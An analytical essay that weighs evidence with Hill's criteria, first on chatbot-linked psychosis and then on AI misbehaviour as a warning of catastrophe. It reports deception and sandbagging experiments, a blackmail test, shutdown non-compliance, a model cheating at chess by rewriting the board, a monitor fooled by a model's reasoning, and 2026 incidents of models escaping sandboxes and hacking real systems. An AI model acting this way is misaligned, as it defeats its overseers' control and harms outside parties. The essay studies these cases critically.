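People given a warm version of the chatbot became more attached to it than people given a cold version, but their health did not measurably differ. For every 23 people given the warm version instead of the cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers call this a sign of dependency, but it is a pattern in questionnaire answers, not an illness.

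Neither trial could have detected an effect on psychosis. If 30 people in 100,000 develop a first psychosis each year, the expected number among 2,028 people in four weeks is about 0.05. Even a tenfold increase in risk would raise that to only about half a case. Researchers also have to protect participants, so such trials leave out the all-night conversations that worry psychiatrists most.

### Hill's viewpoints on the evidence

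The largest gap is in strength of association, Hill's first criterion. None of these studies gives a relative risk of psychosis or suicide for chatbot users, so nobody can calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain an association. Even Müller's small 1939 study compared the smoking habits of men with lung cancer with those of healthy men.

The reports are consistent in that they come from several countries and involve several chatbots. But people chose to send them in, so collecting more reports the same way would repeat the same bias. The studies of loneliness disagree. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) links emotional use of AI companions to lower wellbeing among people with few friends, whereas Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of warmth. Both could be right if chatbots harm isolated people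 and have little effect on everyone else.

Evidence of a dose-response is also mixed. Loneliness rose with minutes of use, but people chose how long to use the chatbot. In the trial that randomised the chatbot's warmth, attachment was greatest at a moderate level of warmth and lower at the highest. This does not count against a causal effect, because people may find an extremely warm chatbot off-putting.

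The reported cases show some specificity. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that most involve delusions without hallucinations or disordered thinking. In the Human Line reports, grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones, as one might expect from chatbots that flatter users. But a patient who also hears voices may get an ordinary diagnosis without anyone asking about chatbots, so such cases may be underreported.

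Plausibility is the strongest part of the case. Suppose a man gives his theory a 1 per cent chance of being right and thinks a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. If he treats each reply as independent evidence, ten agreements will raise his confidence to 91 per cent, even though a chatbot that always agrees has given him no evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational user can be at risk. Restricting the chatbot to facts reduces the risk but does not remove it, presumably because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention.

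In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) ran over 300 conversations in which one copy of a model played a paranoid user and another played the chatbot. Each made the other more paranoid. This shows how the model can respond, but no human took part. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had to discover a rule with an AI's help. It finds that agreeable AI can lead people to beliefs far from the truth, though believing a wrong rule is very different from psychosis.

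Coherence has hardly been tested. If chatbots doubled the risk of first psychosis for all users and half of adults used them, the national rate should rise by half. If they instead multiplied the risk by five for only one user in a hundred, the rate would rise by 2 per cent, too little for anyone to notice. Analogies such as thalidomide and delusions shared between two people are easy to find but add little to the evidence.

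### When OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable model

An OpenAI update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), but OpenAI restored the older model for paying users after protests. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

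These changes could provide the kind of evidence that Hill called experiment. Researchers could compare new cases among ChatGPT users before, during and after the update with cases among users of other chatbots in the same weeks. Reverse causation could not easily explain a rise and fall among ChatGPT users alone, because illnesses that led people to use the chatbot would not follow the timing of an update those people knew nothing about.

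The available data are too weak for this. Of the Human Line reports, 86 gave a date when the harm began, and most of these dates fell between April and September 2025. That fits the theory, but ChatGPT was also gaining users, and in April OpenAI had let it remember earlier conversations. An update that lasted days cannot by itself explain cases that began months later. The survey closed on 2 February 2026, eleven days before GPT-4o's retirement, so it could not show whether cases fell afterwards.

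OpenAI could provide better evidence from its own records. It reported that a later update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 per cent. It did not report whether fewer users showed signs of psychosis afterwards, which would have been more relevant to whether the chatbot was causing them.

### The study that would settle it

The most convincing study would randomly assign some consenting users to a less agreeable chatbot and follow all participants' health records. To have a good chance of detecting a doubled risk of first psychosis, it would need about 73,000 people in each group for a year. That is a large number for a university trial but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Including preparation and analysis, the study would probably take two or three years.

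A case-control study would be faster. Researchers could take people with a first psychosis and similar people without it, and compare their chat records for the year before the first symptoms. If a tenth of the controls were heavy users, about 280 patients and 280 controls would be enough to detect an odds ratio of 2. Chat records show exactly when and how much a person used the chatbot, so the researchers would not have to rely on memory, as Doll and Hill did. They would still have to worry about early symptoms that nobody had noticed.

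The companies would have replaced the models in either study by the time it was finished. The Pulitzer Center describes tests in which GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro endorsed a simulated user's delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely. "Chatbot use" therefore covers more than one exposure. Researchers' findings would stay useful longer if they measured features such as agreeableness, memory and length of conversation, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth.

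The companies have the conversations but not the diagnoses, which health services hold. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) proposes that doctors report suspected cases and that patients donate their transcripts to be linked to health records. This would protect privacy better than handing over everyone's chats, but patients who agree may differ from those who refuse.

### Press coverage, lawsuits and new laws

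Some psychiatrists think the press exaggerates the danger. Alexandre Hudon and his colleagues examined 71 news articles about 36 cases, as he explains in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*. More than half of the cases whose severity was clear were suicides, and the coverage cited formal medical or police records for only one case. Many articles blamed the chatbot but did not consistently mention earlier illness, drugs or other strains.

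Hudon is right that these articles cannot show how common the harm is or what caused it. But selective coverage does not show that the risk is small, because newspapers overlook milder cases and people with delusions may not realise that they are ill.

Lawsuits are going ahead before better studies are available. By 1 December 2026, 33 suits against OpenAI were before one San Francisco judge, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, and so subject to strict product liability law, or a service, as OpenAI argues. Families are also suing Google. Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, has settled several cases.

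Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Whether those claims were unfounded is a different question from whether ChatGPT caused a particular person's illness.

Sixteen American states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. The report acknowledges that there is little population-level evidence that chatbots cause harm, but recommends legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies control the information needed to study it.

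Limited evidence of harm is reasonable grounds for measures that impose little burden, such as reporting serious incidents and opening data to independent researchers. A rule that made chatbots end every emotional conversation would need stronger evidence, because some users say that chatbots have eased their loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and Morrin warns that cutting off a person in distress may itself do harm.

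## AI misbehaviour as early evidence of catastrophe, 2023 to 2026

Doctors can count cases of psychosis among chatbot users, though nobody has yet done it well. Some AI researchers fear that powerful systems could escape human control and kill or subjugate people on a huge scale, but this has never happened, so there are no cases to count. The researchers draw their evidence mostly from *misalignment* in present systems, meaning that a system pursues aims or uses means its developers and users did not intend.

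People who cite this evidence often run three claims together:

- Behaviour: under certain conditions, a model deceives people or does something harmful.
- Training: the way developers trained the model causes this behaviour.
- Forecast: the behaviour is an early sign that stronger systems will cause a catastrophe.

Researchers can test the claims about behaviour and training by repeating the observations and running controlled experiments. They have one advantage over Doll and Hill, who could never see what would have happened to a smoker if he had never smoked. A developer can copy a model, run both copies from the same point with one thing changed for one of them, and count how often each misbehaves.

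Nobody has observed the catastrophe being forecast, so nobody can calculate a relative risk to judge the strength of its association with misbehaviour. Nor can anyone assess temporality, since there is no catastrophe for the misbehaviour to precede. When Auerbach found abnormal cells in smokers' airways, pathologists already knew what lung cancer looked like and who got it. Anyone who treats a model's misbehaviour as a warning of catastrophe has no past cases to compare it with.

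Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Even if every flight had a 28 per cent chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. AI's record is even less informative, because the forecast of catastrophe is about stronger systems than any that have run so far.

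Misbehaviour in present models can still be evidence that a catastrophe is more probable, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the misbehaviour would be if no catastrophe were coming. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent and thinks the incidents of 2026 had a 90 per cent chance of happening if stronger systems are going to be catastrophic. Their estimate should rise to only about 7 per cent if the incidents had a 60 per cent chance of happening anyway, but to 32 per cent if that chance was 10 per cent. Nobody can measure how likely the incidents would be if AI turns out to be safe, so careful people can disagree about what the same incidents show.

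### Models told or trained to misbehave

Researchers sometimes make a model misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, much as Wynder and Graham painted tar on mice. In a well-known experiment on *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers when right ones might reveal dangerous information, and it did. They warned governments and developers to take sandbagging into account when testing what models can do. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that this result is to be expected if models simply follow instructions.

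The sandbagging experiment shows that a model can hide an ability, which is useful for testers to know, but it shows less than the mouse experiment did. Wynder and Graham painted mice with tar, the suspected cause, and waited to see whether cancer appeared, whereas the sandbagging researchers asked for the outcome itself. A closer match would be to train one copy of a model in a suspect way, such as on tasks that reward cheating, leave another copy without that training, and see which one misbehaved in unrelated tasks. The dose would still be a problem, as it was with the mice, because ordinary training might contain far less of the suspect material.

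### Contrived prompts and awareness of being tested

Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI *scheming* (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers collected such anecdotes without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

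An early anecdote about AI has similar faults. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had posed as a blind person to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeated the story rarely mentioned that a researcher had suggested the hiring service and browsed the web for the model.

In many later tests, researchers told a model to reach a goal at all costs and made a harmful act the obvious way to reach it. In one test, a model playing a company's assistant blackmailed an employee over an affair. The researchers acknowledged that they had closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment cannot show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

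Contrived prompts can also confound comparisons between models. Suppose a contrived prompt makes any model misbehave in 30 of 100 runs, and a plain prompt in 2 of 100. If contrived prompts make up 90% of the tests on a new model but 10% of those on an old one, and the rest use plain prompts, the new model will seem to misbehave 5.7 times as often, even if the two are identical. Testing every model on the same prompts removes this problem.

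Testers can also keep a test's structure but change its subject. Some models have carried on with a task after an instruction to shut down, which sounds menacing. For comparison, Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers as often as in the shutdown test, the shutdown result may only reflect contradictory instructions.

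Summerfield and colleagues do accept some of the findings. They agree that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in a study of chess, where it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. They are less convinced by the figure of 8 per cent for DeepSeek's R1, because the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and some may just have been bad moves.

Awareness of being tested is harder to deal with, because it could bias results in either direction. A model might behave better when its input looks like a test, which would hide a danger, or worse if its reasoning treats the harm as unreal. Models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues reply that this does not show a model knows its own situation, any more than a program that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs knows where its computer is. That is fair, but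 a tester mainly needs to know whether behaviour differs between tests and real use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warn that if it does, tests could underestimate the harm a model will do after release.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI companies began to report damage outside the laboratory. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

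All four incidents happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They were also running without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems but stopped after concluding that they were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

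Anthropic at first accepted such statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In a longer assessment in September, it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

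These experiments make it less likely that the simulation story alone explains what Mythos 5 did. They are also good evidence about behaviour, because the researchers compared a model with itself and changed only the suspected influence.

The evidence about training is weaker. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning Mythos 5 had used to explain away signs that it was on the real internet. Such reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks probably did not reward it directly. Additional alignment training reduced it in a separate test, but that result does not show what caused it.

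How common the behaviour is depends on which situations are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, which works out at one in 120 million. But models had both an open connection and a reason to attack something in hardly any of those transcripts. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The practical danger depends on how often people will put models in that position.

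### Hill's viewpoints and the forecast

The evidence that models sometimes act recklessly is fairly consistent. Four incidents came from one partner's exercises and could share a single fault, as could Hill's repeated studies of ulcer patients. But OpenAI's models had broken out of a different environment, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

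Specificity matters more for the forecast. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercise. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no aims beyond the task and no attempt to hide what they had done. The incidents therefore support the fear that a powerful model might do great damage while carrying out an order, but give much less support to the fear that a model will secretly pursue its own goals.

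The forecast would also gain support if misbehaviour increased with ability, but the evidence so far suggests the opposite. Biased reasoning has generally become less common in Anthropic's newer models, and the two that it tested in the simulation caused harm less than half as often as Mythos 5. The comparison is uncertain because these two models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Danger can also increase while the rate of misbehaviour falls. If a new model misbehaves a third as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage more than triples.

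The evidence for plausibility is stronger. Developers train models by rewarding results, and researchers have documented many cases in which a badly specified reward led a system to do something its developers did not want. For this reason, Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible in theory. Nobody knows whether developers will correct such faults before models can do irreparable harm.

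The California report draws an analogy with nuclear weapons, noting that nobody has to see one explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists could calculate a bomb's energy from a theory they had already tested in the laboratory, and there is no comparable theory of what a much stronger AI model will do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether such systems would try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests.

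### An outside review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic has tried to weigh all this evidence about its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) called the risk low. It argued, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm. It also conceded that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow.

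Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI models. In October, their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

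This verdict is little reassurance about the forecast. If a model is safe only because it lacks the ability to cause harm, a more capable one may not be safe. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research.

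The reviewers depended on the company they were reviewing. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to keep it from competitors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, citing its social ties to AI companies' staff and Anthropic's power to withdraw access. Cigarette companies could reject candidates for the Surgeon General's committee but could not veto its report. METR has nonetheless published unwelcome conclusions, including that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

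### How much evidence should AI policy require?

Casper and colleagues use the history of tobacco to argue against demanding too much evidence before regulating AI. They quote a cancer doctor who urged Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare his words with a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill on similar grounds. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret his part in its campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

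The comparison shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that every such call is one. By 1965 dozens of studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and thousands of people were dying of the disease every year. In 2024 there were no known deaths from an AI system escaping control.

Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. As with Fisher's consultancy, these ties are a reason to check the argument but do not refute it.

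The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish limits on what developers may do with their systems from procedural rules, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They think ignorance can justify postponing the limits, but is a reason to adopt the procedural rules at once, because those produce evidence. The California report, which Bommasani helped to write, also recommends disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. But procedural rules can be burdensome too. A required outside assessment could delay a model for months, so the burden of each rule matters more than its type.

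Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose book *AI Snake Oil* is quoted by Casper and colleagues, think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. Their objection is reasonable for figures such as the one in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Such a figure reflects how worried one person is and is not a measurement like Hammond and Horn's death rates.

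But a government that refuses to estimate the probability of harm from AI still has to judge whether it is high enough to act on. Leaving AI alone makes sense only if the probability is below the action threshold, which is the burden of acting divided by the damage that acting would prevent. Suppose one adviser puts the probability at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. Both should support a rule with a threshold of 0.01 per cent. Their disagreement matters only for measures with a threshold between their estimates, such as 2 per cent.

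*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post from early 2026, makes the related objection that people often treat evidence of one thing, such as progress on programming tests, as evidence of another, such as AI that can do everything. It calls for extraordinary evidence for drastic measures but supports cheap general preparations for a crisis. A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision that needs reasons. Both are right if, as Hill thought, the standard of evidence depends on the measure.

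The tobacco comparison also fails for the companies' public statements. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) notes that cigarette makers answered unfavourable findings by asking for more evidence, whereas the heads of AI companies advertise the dangers of their own products. He thinks talk of extinction distracts from present problems such as discrimination and makes the companies seem the only ones able to manage the technology. But when Meta and YouTube were sued over present harm, their experts argued, as cigarette makers had, that the evidence was too weak.

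A company risks little by giving general warnings about the future, and they may make its product look powerful, so they are poor evidence that the danger is real. A company's disclosure that its own model broke into someone else's systems is more credible, because it exposes the company to lawsuits and regulation.

Other researchers want to collect better evidence about ordinary failures. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) cites Hill as a precedent for acting before anyone understands the mechanism. He proposes using eight standard fields to record every exchange between an AI system and a professional, such as a doctor or lender. Another AI model would score how well the advice fitted the rules and the evidence, and researchers would later check whether bad outcomes were more common when scores were low. So far he has shown only that the scoring model gave a small published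 set of exchanges the same scores twice.

The main weakness, which Tempest-Walters acknowledges, is that an AI model would be judging systems like itself. Anthropic has already met this problem with one of its new automated monitors, which would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. The proposal also depends on comparing scores with outcomes, so it could help with bad loans and wrong diagnoses but not with a catastrophe that has never occurred.

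### Four measures of 2026

Hill asked for slight evidence before a cheap restriction and very strong evidence before a burdensome one. Companies and legislators took or proposed measures in 2026 that differ greatly in this respect:

| Measure | Burden if the alarm is false | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Staff time and embarrassment | Models sometimes do serious harm |
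| Shelving one release | Lost sales for one company | This model is unreliable in ordinary use |
| Delaying training by six weeks | Lost progress for one company | The next model may be dangerous, and the time will make it safer |
| Blocking a model by law | Lost benefits for everyone who would have used it | This model is likely enough to cause severe harm |

The case for incident reporting does not depend on the forecast, because the break-ins have already happened. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. But a company that reports voluntarily can choose what to leave out, and one that reports honestly may look worse than a rival that keeps quiet. A legal requirement would reduce both problems with little downside.

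Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short in alignment tests. The decision resembles Hill's example of replacing a suspect oil with a safer one. Fair evidence that a model deceives, or has trouble staying within authorised tasks, is enough to hold it back when a better version may be weeks away. OpenAI released a later model in November.

The case for the training delay depends more on the forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If so, the delay is worthwhile only if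 Anthropic makes real improvements in those six weeks. Because Anthropic chose the delay and bears most of the cost, it needs less evidence than a government would need to impose one on every company.

Blocking a model by law requires the most evidence, since a mistake could deprive millions of people of a useful product. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, though none has become law. Creating this power is much less disruptive than using it, so Congress could reasonably create it on present evidence and require strong evidence about a particular model before officials block it. The law would have to state which test results or incidents are enough, because if officials had to wait for proof of catastrophe, they could act only after one had happened.
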